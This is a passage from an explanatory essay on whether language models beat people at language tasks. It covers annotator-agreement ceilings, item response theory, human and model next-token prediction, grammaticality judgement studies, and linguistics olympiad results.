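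The method starts by limiting how accurate people can be. Two people who are both right necessarily agree, so people who often disagree can't all be right very often. If two equally accurate annotators (people who label the items) agree on 81% of them, each is right on at most 90%, because $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. This assumes that an annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right on items that another annotator got right. For $K$ annotators, where $P(\ell_i=\ell_j)$ is how often annotators $i$ and $j$ give the same label, average accuracy is at most

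$$U = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(\ell_i=\ell_j)}$$

The sum counts each annotator as agreeing perfectly with himself, so $U$ is rather loose when there are few annotators. Xu and colleagues mostly use a tighter approximation that leaves out these self-pairings.

The next step is to find a lower bound on the model's accuracy. Let $L$ be how often the model agrees with the annotators' combined label, for example their majority vote. This counts the model as right when it repeats a mistake in the combined label, and as wrong when it is right but the combined label is not. If the second case is at least as common as the first, $L$ can't be higher than the model's true accuracy. So if $L$ is greater than $U$, we can conclude, without knowing the right answers, that the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

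Xu and colleagues applied this to SNLI, an inference test with 10,000 pairs of sentences. The approximate ceiling for people was 87.9%, and a model called SemBERT agreed with the combined human labels 91.9% of the time. After allowing for the limited number of items, the method gave over 99.9% confidence that SemBERT beat the average annotator. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence expresses a positive or a negative opinion, StructBERT agreed with the combined labels 97.1% of the time, against a ceiling of 93.9%. The confidence that it beat the average annotator was only 62%, because the test had just 1,821 items.

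These confidence figures depend on the assumption about shared mistakes, which is doubtful for models trained on human labels. In a hypothetical yes/no test, for example, a fifth of the items are misleading, and most annotators get them wrong. The model has learned from such annotators and gets these items wrong every time.

| Invented test | Ordinary items (80%) | Misleading items (20%) | Whole test |
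|---|---|---|---|
| An annotator is right | 95% | 40% | 84% |
| The model is right | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| Two annotators agree | 90.5% | 52% | 82.8% |
| The model agrees with the majority of five | 99.9% | 68.3% | 93.6% |

The approximate ceiling for people is $\sqrt{0.828}$, or 91.0%, and the stricter formula gives 92.9%. The model scores 93.6%, above both, so it would count as superhuman under this method even though it is 4 points less accurate than the average annotator. Adding more items of the same kind would only increase confidence in this wrong conclusion.

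Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on computer-generated pictures, where the task was to name the most common colour or shape and the right answers were known. The assumptions held, but this is weak evidence that they hold for SNLI, where models can learn the annotators' habits. The researchers recommend checking the assumptions against a small set of trustworthy labels wherever possible. For the contract test, several senior lawyers could produce these labels by spending a day on each of 50 disputed clauses. Even if the assumptions hold, the method compares a model only with the average annotator, not the best one.

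Many language tasks don't have a fixed list of labels. If the model and the lawyers each write an explanation of a contract, somebody has to judge which is better. The usual answer is a panel of experts who don't know who wrote what. Testers should publish how often the experts agree, with a correction for luck. One common measure is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If two graders each approve 90% of the explanations and agree on 82% of them, kappa is zero despite the high agreement, because graders who each approved 90% at random would also agree 82% of the time ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

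Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. A panel that can't follow an unusually good legal argument may agree that it is bad, and the model's score will then stop rising once its work exceeds the panel's understanding. Giving graders more time, access to sources and the other side's objections may help, but it's hard to know how much.

Measuring real-world outcomes avoids some of this dependence on graders, because no one has to recognise good prose. Testers could randomly give tenants either the model's explanation of a lease or a lawyer's, then check whether they pay the right deposit and give notice on time. But outcomes depend on much besides the explanation, so such tests need many people. Testers would need about 1,600 tenants for each explanation to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share who get everything right. They would also need to choose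 the outcome carefully, since an explanation could get tenants to pay on time by frightening them.

### From scores to abilities

A percentage of right answers depends on how many hard questions the test contains. Item response theory, a set of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of the items and the ability of the test-takers together. In one common version, the probability that somebody answers an item correctly is

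$$P = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the reader's ability, $b$ is the item's difficulty, $c$ is the chance that a very weak reader gets the item right by guessing, and $a$ is how sharply the item separates strong readers from weak ones. If an item has four options, $c$ is 0.25. When $a$ is 1, a reader whose ability equals that item's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering correctly, and a reader two units more able has a 91% chance.

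The people in a human baseline don't all have to answer the same questions, because the model adjusts for how hard each person's questions were. It can also expose bad questions. If strong readers get a question wrong more often than weak readers, $a$ is negative, and the testers should check the answer key.

Romero and colleagues point out that the estimates need a lot of data from a representative group. The estimates also assume that the same items are hard for everyone. Romero and colleagues argue that people's errors and AI systems' errors are correlated when difficulty is measured well, but there are exceptions, such as GPT-4's trouble with counting letters. Testers can look for items on which the model does much better or worse than people of similar overall ability, and report those items separately.

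As with GPT-5, a perfect score doesn't show how high a model's ability is, because the formula always fits better when that ability is set higher. Adding harder questions helps only while some people can still answer them. If everyone in the sample fails a question, their answers can't show whether one person in a thousand could answer it or nobody could.

Item response theory also can't show whether the "ability" it measures is reading ability, which is a question of construct validity. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tries to estimate the abilities behind a large collection of benchmark scores. Psychologists do this for people by using latent factor models, which explain why certain scores rise and fall together in terms of a few hidden abilities. For example, a verbal ability may explain why people who do well on one vocabulary test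 also do well on others.

According to Kearns, this goes wrong with language models because they differ so much in size. Larger models tend to do better at nearly everything, so the analysis produces one dominant "ability" that mostly reflects size. Computer scientists have an alternative based on scaling laws, which predict performance from a model's size and training, but it ignores measurement error and so fits quirks of the particular benchmarks. Kearns combines the two approaches in a statistical model where size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some error. The combined model fitted results from a public leaderboard better than the psychologists' version did, and it was better than the computer scientists' at predicting scores on benchmarks it hadn't used.

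That is useful evidence that the estimated abilities are more than artefacts of individual tests. It doesn't show how models compare with people, because all the scores come from models. Kearns also suggests that, by the law of large numbers, many imperfect benchmarks together can give a good estimate. This is true when their errors are independent, but if five reading tests have all leaked into the training data, their average will be inflated too.

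For a simpler check, the company with the contract test should write several tests of contract reading in different formats and see whether they rank the lawyers and models in a similar order. It should also give them a general-knowledge test. If a model's lead on contracts disappears when the testers compare the model with lawyers who scored as well on general knowledge, the contract test was probably measuring knowledge.

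### Publication and outside checks

Readers can't judge most of this from a single human average. Tedeschi and colleagues recommend publishing each person's answers, along with details of recruitment, training, pay and background. Other researchers could then recalculate the human score under a different rule, compare the best and worst participants, and see whether a majority vote had raised the baseline. They could also count how many people beat the model, a number that the sample-size calculation above requires and that can't be worked out from an average.

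In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) turn similar advice into a checklist for the reports that AI companies publish about their models. They consulted 23 experts and wrote it for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, but most of it also applies to tests of language ability. According to the checklist, a company that compares its model with people should report who the participants were, how the testers recruited them and got them to perform well, how they scored, and how their test differed from the model's. A company with no human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison.

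Under the checklist, companies should also state what result would have proved their conclusion wrong, and whether they committed to that criterion before seeing the data. For the contract test, the company could announce in advance that it will drop its claim if more than 1% of lawyers beat the model. Without this commitment, it could test several groups and publish only the comparison its model won.

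STREAM grades only the reporting, so a complete report can still describe a bad test. Burnell and colleagues therefore want an independent third party to audit both the tasks and the results. An auditor can inspect private test items that the company can't publish without making them useless for future tests, and can rerun the model to check the score.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM checklist. All three reports included some of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently, and a few were missing from every report.

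## Are models better than people at predicting text?

In a test of text prediction, the right answer is whatever comes next in the text, so nobody has to write an answer key. Text prediction is also the task that developers train language models on. Even small models from 2019 were better at it than people. It is much less clear how far that lead extends to other uses of language.

Researchers use two scores. Top-1 accuracy is the share of tokens for which the predictor's first choice was right. The other score is perplexity. If the predictor gave the $N$ actual tokens probabilities $p_1$ to $p_N$, then

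$$\text{perplexity} = 2^L, \qquad L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p_i$$

Here $L$ is the average loss in bits. A perplexity of 4 means the predictor was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

In this invented example, two predictors read "She put the kettle on" one word at a time.

| Actual next word | Predictor A's probability | Predictor B's probability | First choice of both? |
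|---|---|---|---|
| put | 1/4 | 1/16 | no |
| the | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |
| kettle | 1/16 | 1/256 | no |
| on | 1/2 | 1/2 | yes |

A and B both have a top-1 accuracy of 50%. Their average losses are 2 bits and 3.5 bits, so A's perplexity is 4 and B's is 11.3. B's loss is higher mainly because it gave "kettle" hardly any probability.

Training rewards a model for lowering its perplexity, so perplexity is the more relevant score for models. But a person can't write down a probability for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary, so top-1 accuracy is much easier to measure in people.

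### Guessing games

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), the mathematician Claude Shannon used a person's guesses to estimate how much information English carries per letter. The subject guessed each letter or space in an unfamiliar passage, trying again until he got it right. In one typical run of 102 symbols, the first guess was right 79 times and the second 8 times.

The number of guesses doesn't reveal the probabilities in the guesser's head, but it does limit how uncertain the next letter can be. If $q_i$ is the share of symbols that the subject found on guess $i$, the uncertainty $F$ in bits per letter satisfies

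$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1})\log_2 i \;\le\; F \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i$$

The upper limit holds because an identical twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses, could reconstruct the passage from the number of guesses each letter took, so those numbers carry as much information as the letters. The lower limit strictly holds only for an ideal guesser, though Shannon thought it was safe to apply it to people too. When the subject knew the previous 100 letters, the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, equivalent to choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters. These figures can't be compared directly with a model's perplexity, which is measured per token.

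In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment*, Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019) object that Shannon relied on a single subject, and they ran a much larger version of his experiment with online workers. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A player who divides all her money among the symbols in proportion to the probabilities she assigns them ends the round with $27p$ times what she had, where $p$ is the probability she gave the correct symbol. Her winnings can therefore be used to calculate how much probability she gave to the correct symbols, which a count of guesses can't.

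In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) made the first direct comparison between people and modern language models on ordinary web text. They recruited 60 people from the staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, and from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. Each participant guessed a random piece of a web page one token at a time and saw the right answer after every guess.

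The players made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same text. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), beat every player. Practice didn't seem to help much, as the seven players who guessed more than 500 tokens scored between 26% and 32%.

Even if 60 randomly chosen people all lose to a model, up to 4.9% of the population could still be better than it, and the 60 people tested here weren't randomly chosen. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but they think it very unlikely that even the best person could beat the larger ones. The average player would have had to nearly double their score to match GPT-3.

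They also checked whether models had memorized the test, which would have made them more accurate on text from their training data than on similar text that their developers had kept out of training. GPT-Neo-125M was right on 48.1% of tokens in the training text and 48.3% in the other text. For GPT-J, a larger model, the figures were 57.9% and 58.0%.

A more serious complaint is that people don't think in tokens. A model's vocabulary might split an unusual surname into three fragments based on letter statistics, so a player who knows which surname is coming still has to guess where the first fragment ends. The website stopped players from entering strings that weren't tokens, but the players hadn't studied the splitting rules. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably.

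This may show that tokens had put the players at a disadvantage. It may also be a side effect of the filter, which drops many rare names. Models know far more than people about how often those names occur. An earlier experiment that Shlegeris and colleagues cite also found that models did better than people. On a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

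### Estimating a person's perplexity

Some people had believed that humans were still ahead on perplexity. A 2020 presentation on GPT-3 reported a perplexity of about 12 for humans and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a 2017 study whose participants rated sentences for how human they sounded, but didn't predict any text. The researchers estimated human perplexity by drawing a curve relating the ratings of several weak models' sentences to those models' perplexity, then extending it far beyond the data to the rating that human sentences received.

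In their own method, people judge relative likelihoods. A player reads up to 120 tokens of a web page and sees two candidates for the next token. One is the actual token and the other comes from GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters. The player estimates the probability that the first candidate is the actual token, choosing from eleven options between 1% and 99%. If she gives the actual token 80% and the other token 20%, she considers the other token a quarter as likely.

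Call the text so far $c$, the actual token $y$, and the person's probability for any token $h$. The answer gives the ratio $r(x,y|c) = h(x|c)/h(y|c)$ for a rival $x$. A person's probabilities for all tokens must add up to 1, so

$$h(y|c) = \frac{1}{\sum_x r(x,y|c)}$$

where the sum includes $y$ itself, with a ratio of 1. If the only possible tokens were "tea", "coffee" and "soup", the actual token was "tea", and the player thought coffee half as likely and soup a quarter as likely, the sum would be 1.75 and her probability for "tea" would be 57%.

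With a real vocabulary the sum has 50,000 terms. The researchers therefore asked about only a few rivals, drawn at random from GPT-2 small's own predictions. If GPT-2 small gives token $x$ a probability of $g(x|c)$, the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$h(y|c) \approx \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{r(x_i,y|c)}{g(x_i|c)}\right)^{-1}$$

Dividing by $g$ corrects for the fact that likely tokens come up more often in the draw.

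The calculation combines answers from different players, so it assumes that they all assign the same probabilities to the next token. It also assumes that players answer to earn the most points. Because the rival token always came from a model, a shrewd player might look for signs of machine writing instead of judging which token was more likely. The researchers weighted the scoring so that this wouldn't help, but some players found the scoring hard to understand, and the researchers call the assumption of optimal play questionable.

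Having only eleven options is another problem. Suppose a player is certain of the right token and rates each of the other 49,999 at 1%, the lowest option. The first formula then puts her probability for the right token at only about 1 in 506. In practice she would rate only a handful of the other tokens, and the small number of draws tends to make perplexities look too low for both people and models. In a check on models, with about 40 draws per text, this error was at most half a bit.

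For a fair comparison, the researchers estimated the models' perplexity with the same procedure, and also with the models' answers rounded to the same eleven options. People did worse than GPT-2 small, and the gap between people and models was much larger than half a bit. Some of that gap probably reflects people's difficulty putting numbers on their confidence rather than difficulty with English. There is still no trustworthy figure for human perplexity, and the 29% in the first game is firmer evidence that models predict better.

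### Where the advantage comes from

Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, attribute the models' lead to two kinds of memory. One is long-term memory of the training text. An English-speaking child has met at most 100 million words by age 12, while developers have trained models such as Meta's Llama 3 on up to 15 trillion, about 150,000 times as many. Models can also remember a passage after seeing it only a few times. A model is therefore likely to complete "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" with "Tupelo", while many readers have never learned that fact or have forgotten it. Models have the same advantage with idioms from unfamiliar dialects and the wording of famous documents.

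Models also have a better short-term memory of the text they are predicting. Most language models are Transformers, networks that store a representation of every earlier word in their window and can use any of them to predict the next word. The window can hold an entire book, and the stored representations don't fade. A minor character who reappears after 200 pages of a novel is therefore easier for a model to predict than for a reader. When researchers repeated a passage within a text, models gave the repeated words probabilities close to 1, while people predicted them much less accurately.

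Reading speed provides some evidence for this explanation. People read predictable words faster, so psychologists have used models' probabilities to predict how long readers will spend on each word. They measure that time by tracking readers' eyes or by having readers press a key to reveal each word. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better. With larger models trained on more text, the relationship reversed. Oh and Linzen show the reversal in two datasets, one of key-press times for stories and articles and one of eye movements for newspaper editorials.

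The newer models give high probabilities to words that slow readers down, especially proper names, and the mismatch on names is worse for larger models. The direction of the mismatch matters because a bad predictor would also fit readers badly, so a worse fit alone wouldn't show that models are ahead of readers. Models trained on less text fit readers better, and a 2023 study by Oh and Schuler found the best fit at about two billion tokens. Some extra training on biology and physics textbooks improved the fit for readers who knew those subjects, but too much made it worse.

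Something similar happens with sentences that strain a reader's short-term memory. Many people stumble over "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, but models' probabilities predict only mild difficulty. Weakening a model's access to earlier words often makes its predictions match human reading times better, though a 2025 study by Thamma and Heilbron found that human-like forgetting made them match worse.

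Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from people reading ordinary articles, and no experiment has varied what readers knew or how much they had to remember. They propose asking readers which facts they already knew and measuring how quickly they read sentences containing those facts. If the explanation is right, much of the models' lead in prediction comes from knowledge and recall. As with reading tests, it is then doubtful that this lead shows better understanding.

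### From predicting text to other skills

Yudkowsky (2023) argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. He is responding to the argument, often made, that a model trained on human writing can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. One of his examples is a web page that lists hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash is a short code that a computer can calculate from a text in an instant, but working back from the code to the text is practically impossible. Whoever made the page only had to calculate each hash from its text, but a perfect predictor sees the hash first and would have to work out the text from it.

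More ordinary writing is also harder to predict than to write. A scientist can run an experiment and then report the result, but a predictor has to anticipate it. The predictor also has to anticipate which mistakes a person will make, which the person doesn't have to do. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that models which get very good at it probably won't think like humans.

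Some evidence suggests that training on prediction produces skills people lack. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a task in which people and a model had to pick which of two blog posts was by a man, when the other was by a woman. Five annotators labelled 100 pairs and were right 60% of the time, while the model was right 80% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. It makes sense that a text predictor would pick up this skill, because clues about the writer help it predict the next word.

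The researchers got the 80% without giving the model any right answers. Their method searches for a set of labels $D$ that scores highly on

$$U(D) = \alpha\,P(D) - I(D)$$

where $P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions (such as choosing both posts in a pair), and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. They then train the model on the labels it found. Training on the true answers also gave 80%. Commercial chat models did worse, and so did the model when the researchers prompted it with the annotators' labels, so simply asking a chatbot can miss an ability that prediction training has produced.

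Wen and colleagues describe models as strongly superhuman at this task. The margin of error on the human score is about 10 points, so the 20-point gap is probably real. But even if the model beat each of the five annotators, up to 45% of people could still outperform it. People who study writing style professionally might also do much better than 60%.

The replies to Yudkowsky mostly accept that training on human text doesn't limit models to human-level ability, but they dispute what follows from that. One reply under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* points out that brains also learn by predicting sensory input, which is just as hard to do perfectly, so the difficulty of the perfect task doesn't show that models surpass people. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes the same comparison with brains. Another reply doubts that real models, with limited size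 and training text, will ever come close to perfect prediction, and sees little to learn from imagining that they do. Yudkowsky answered that he had meant only to refute the claim that human text limits models to human level. He seems to be right about that, but it leaves open which abilities a real model will acquire, and in what order.

GPT-2 predicted web text better than people did, yet people wrote far more coherent text. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible way to continue, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones. A small model can gain a lot of accuracy from knowing which names and stock phrases are common, but that knowledge doesn't help it keep an argument coherent for a page.

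Long answers are also difficult because a model has to continue from its own earlier words, including its mistakes, as the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued. If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of writing 200 tokens without an error is $0.99^{200}$, or about 13%. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, think a model that usually picks the right token could check its work and go back. They are more concerned that training on prediction might fail to teach the right token in the first place.

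They tested this with a simple puzzle. Several roads lead out from a central town, and each passes through a string of other towns. The model is given a jumbled list of the road segments and has to write the route from the centre to a given destination. The easy way is to work backwards from the destination. During training, however, the model is shown the correct route up to each town it has to predict. From the second town onwards, it can just look up which segment starts at the last town shown, without planning. This doesn't work for the first town, where the roads divide, and the model never learns to choose the right road. Transformers failed on new puzzles of the same kind, and so did models built on Mamba, a different design. In some settings, models learned the puzzle when they had to predict several tokens at once without seeing the correct earlier ones.

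The puzzle is artificial, and it tests models trained only to predict the next token. Developers now add other kinds of training, and a later review posted under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* calls the question of what prediction alone could achieve "academic in 2024". A current model may plan and write much better than its skill at prediction would suggest, because developers have trained it directly on those tasks.

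## Do models judge and analyse grammar better than people?

A program that predicts text has to learn some grammar, because most of the text it trains on is grammatical. Linguists disagree about how much it learns and about how to find out.

One way is to ask. The researcher shows the model a sentence, asks whether it is grammatically correct, and checks the answer against a linguist's verdict. The other way is to compare the probabilities that the model gives to two sentences that differ in a single grammatical detail, which linguists call a minimal pair:

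- The moon emerges.
- The moon emerge.

The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. Researchers usually report surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability, so the grammatical sentence should have the lower surprisal.

A model that had never seen the word "grammatical" would fail the first test, however good its English was. The second test avoids this problem, but people can't report the probability of a sentence, so we can only compare models with them indirectly.

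### Asking for a verdict

In 2023, Dentella, Günther and Leivada asked several OpenAI models whether 80 English sentences were grammatical. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), the models did better than chance but poorly overall. They also tended to say yes and often changed their answer when asked about the same sentence again, unlike the people who took the test.

Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2024), in *Language in vivo vs. in silico*, tested whether larger models do better. They showed Bard, ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 a set of 40 sentences, ten times each. Half were ungrammatical, and all belonged to four kinds that had given earlier models trouble. One kind was centre embedding, which nests one clause inside another and that one inside a third, as in this shortened example, "The shirt that the seamstress who the officer had investigated needed to be cleaned".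 It is ungrammatical because it lacks a verb for what the seamstress did to the shirt, but many readers don't notice.

ChatGPT-4 correctly judged whether sentences were grammatical 80% of the time, compared with 76% for a group of 80 people. Its lead came entirely from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. It got only about two thirds of the ungrammatical ones right. When shown the same sentence again, it changed its answer 12.5% of the time, compared with 9.6% for people. Dentella and colleagues conclude that models still aren't sensitive to grammar in the way people are.

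These gaps are small, because 4 percentage points on a 40-sentence test is fewer than two sentences. ChatGPT-4's training data may also have included the test sentences, which the researchers had already put online.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied to the 2023 study in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They point out that people had to press one of two keys, while the models could answer in any form. When they gave four models the same instructions as the people, the tendency to say yes disappeared in three of them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 then scored higher than people.

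The reply also disputes the answer key. The key marks "The foreman who supervised the coal miners saved themselves" (slightly shortened here) as ungrammatical because there is only one foreman, but some English speakers use "themselves" for one person. The key also marks sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work" as ungrammatical, but 43% of the participants accepted them. These people may speak a slightly different English from the one the key is based on.

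GPT-4's win over ordinary speakers shows that it agreed with the linguists' answer key more often than the speakers did. If English grammar is whatever English speakers accept, then speakers as a group can't be wrong about it. A model could still be better than any one speaker at predicting what the group accepts, but a fixed key doesn't measure that.

For the second kind of test, Hu and colleagues wrote a matching partner for each of the 80 sentences. The models gave the grammatical version a higher probability nearly every time, except with centre embedding. People were right about the centre-embedding sentences only 47.1% of the time. The less surprising a sentence was to the models relative to its partner, the more people accepted it (a correlation of about −0.7).

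### What a sentence's probability can show

Leivada and other critics object that people can judge a sentence on its own, without comparing it to another. They argue that if a model's probabilities reflect grammar, some cut-off probability should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain why there is no such cut-off. They suppose that a writer starts with a message and occasionally makes a mistake in putting it into words. A sentence's probability therefore depends on how common its message is as well as on its grammar. Let $\epsilon$ be the small chance of a mistake and $K$ the number of equally likely mistakes. For two sentences with the same message, one correct and one containing a single mistake, their assumptions imply

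$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{faulty})} \approx \frac{K}{\epsilon}$$

When two sentences express the same message, the probability of the message cancels out. If writers make a mistake in one sentence out of 100, and there are ten equally likely mistakes, the correct sentence is about 1,000 times as probable as each faulty one. But when the messages differ, a common message with a mistake can be more probable than a rare message without one. For example, GPT-2 gives "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

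The researchers tested this account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. As they predicted, probability poorly separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when they weren't paired. The models' preferences within pairs correlated with people's.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, tested whether bad grammar surprises models in a way that other oddities don't. They gave eight models 50 sentences of each of these types:

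| "John was craving a glass of ..." | What is odd about it |
|---|---|
| cold water | Nothing |
| cold beer | Nothing, but the phrase is rarer |
| water cold | The word order is ungrammatical |
| cold tears | People don't normally crave tears |
| cold laptops | Nobody can drink a laptop |

The "cold laptops" sentences had the highest surprisal in all eight models. The "water cold" sentences had about the same surprisal as the "cold tears" sentences in seven models, and lower surprisal in the eighth. If surprisal measured grammar, the "water cold" sentences should have stood out as more surprising.

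The formula predicts this. If a message about a glass of cold laptops is a million times rarer than one about cold water, it will be less probable than "water cold" even though it is grammatical. The two groups' results are therefore compatible, and both show that a low probability isn't enough to identify a sentence as ungrammatical.

Leivada and colleagues go further and reject minimal pairs as evidence of grammatical knowledge. They argue that if the only thing wrong with a sentence is its grammar, surprisal is bound to reflect that. But controlled experiments isolate a cause by keeping everything else the same, and nothing would lead a model that hadn't learned the rule to prefer the grammatical sentence. Minimal pairs still can't show superhuman ability, because models already score close to 100% on most of them.

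### Do competent speakers need to judge grammar?

Lupyan (2025), in *Large language models have learned to use language*, thinks linguists attach too much importance to explicit judgements. His five-year-old speaks very well but can't say what makes a sentence ungrammatical, so the same failure in a model is weak evidence that it lacks command of the language. Lupyan, who also co-wrote the 2024 reply, accepts that many adults untrained in linguistics can make such judgements, and says that models can too.

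He also describes an informal experiment in which people and GPT-5 wrote grammatical sentences that were as meaningless as possible, such as "Let velvet measure tomorrow with raisins". Participants rated the two sets as about equally meaningless. This suggests that GPT-5 separates grammar from meaning about as well as ordinary adults do, but not that it does so better.

Models trained only to predict text seem unable to judge explicitly whether a sentence is grammatical, even though they assign higher probabilities to grammatical sentences. According to Lupyan, the ability appears after a little extra training on instructions and answers, none of which are about grammaticality. So a model's probabilities can reflect a grammatical rule before the model can answer questions about it. By the same reasoning, a model that judges grammaticality better than people may not use language better than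 they do.

### Drawing trees and finding sound rules

Linguists also explain how sentences are built, often by drawing tree diagrams that show which words belong together. Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) tested four models on this kind of analysis in *Large linguistic models*. In one task, the model had to draw a tree for each meaning of an ambiguous sentence. For example, "Eliza wanted her cast out" can mean that Eliza wanted a plaster cast removed or a woman expelled.

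Another task used small invented languages, each with 40 words and a hidden sound rule. In one of them, consonants such as *f* and *s* become long between vowels, as in "affo" and "amessi". The model had to state the rule, including where it applies. All the sentences and languages were new, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. Three graduate students in linguistics marked each answer right or wrong, and the majority decided.

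| Task (30 items each) | o1 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Draw trees for an ambiguous sentence | 63% | 33% or less |
| Draw a phrase inside another of the same type | 87% | about 36% |
| Show where a moved word came from | 93% | 20–27% |
| State where a sound rule applies | 63% | under 14% |

OpenAI's o1, unlike the other three models, works through a problem in writing before it answers. It also correctly extended a centre-embedded sentence to produce "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed was unprecedented".

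Most English speakers have never learned to draw these trees, so linguists are the more useful comparison, but here they marked the answers instead of taking the test. o1 satisfied them 63% of the time, and a linguist might not have scored 100% either. These results are for a preview version of o1 from September 2024, so they probably understate what current models can do.

### Linguistics olympiads

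Linguistics olympiads offer a better comparison with people. In these contests, secondary-school students get a few words or sentences, usually with translations, from a language they have probably never seen. They work out the rules and apply them to new examples. The problems require no training in linguistics.

Early results were poor. *LINGOLY* (2024) tested 11 models on 1,133 problems, and the best model scored 38.7% on the harder problems. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) found that models struggled most with languages that build words from many parts. The models did better when the researchers split the words into those parts first, so some of the difficulty probably came from how models divide text into tokens.

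A model can also get an answer right because it already knows the language. GPT-4o translated a sentence into Welsh correctly even after researchers had removed the information needed to solve the puzzle. To prevent this, *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) changed the spelling in 82 problems from the UK olympiad while keeping the rules intact. In Turkish, for instance, the ending that means "without" is *-siz* after *e* or *i*, but *-suz* after *o* or *u*. The new spelling has to keep *e* and *i* in one group and *o* and *u* in another, or the pattern would disappear.

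The best models scored about 59% on the original problems. On the respelled ones, GPT-5 came first with 48%, scoring 81% on the easiest level and about 31% on the hardest. Strange spelling may itself make a puzzle harder, so lost knowledge of the languages may not explain the whole drop. In a trial with 172 people, performance was 5.7% lower on respelled problems. The trial used six problems easy enough for beginners to attempt, so it doesn't show how GPT-5 would compare with olympiad contestants.

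The International Linguistics Olympiad, the largest of these contests, brought together 255 students from 46 countries in 2026. *Can GPT-5 Pro win the gold medal on International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL)?* (yongzx, 2025) reports an informal test in which GPT-5 Pro fell short of a gold medal. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) describes a much stronger test, in which models received the five individual problems from the 2026 contest while these were still secret. Members of the official jury then marked five systems' answers by the same rules as the students', without knowing which system had written which answers.

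Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 79.5 points, above the gold-medal cut-off of 70.0, and would have come fourth. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 60.5, enough for silver. An ensemble of four mid-sized open models scored 20.3, worse than half the students, even though the researchers used the answer key to pick its best answer to each task.

Opus 4.8 outscored nearly 99% of the contestants, many of whom had qualified through national olympiads. Three students did better, so it wasn't superhuman even against this group, and the contest doesn't show how it would compare with professional linguists. But the result is the clearest evidence so far that a model can analyse unfamiliar languages better than almost all of a strong group of people.

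Prior knowledge of the five languages doesn't seem to explain the result. When the researchers removed the languages' names and background information, Opus 4.8's automatic score fell by 3 points. But the margin of error runs from a 15-point fall to a 10-point rise, so this check alone can't rule out a sizeable benefit from prior knowledge. In a separate quiz, models had to pick the real word in a language from four options. GPT-5.6 Sol got 75% right and Opus 4.8 got 52.5%, yet Opus 4.8 did much better on the olympiad problems.

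The jury found that good students usually gave one compact explanation for the whole problem, while models often reasoned question by question. On a problem about colour words in Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea, Gemini's first explanation was that the names of objects came from doubled colour words. On a later question directly about how the colour words were formed, it gave the right explanation, which contradicted the first. The models may have reasoned this way partly because the researchers asked them for a separate explanation with every task. But the strongest models also missed some general patterns that students found, such as a part of the Komnzo verb that marks the non-recent past.

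### Learning a language from one book

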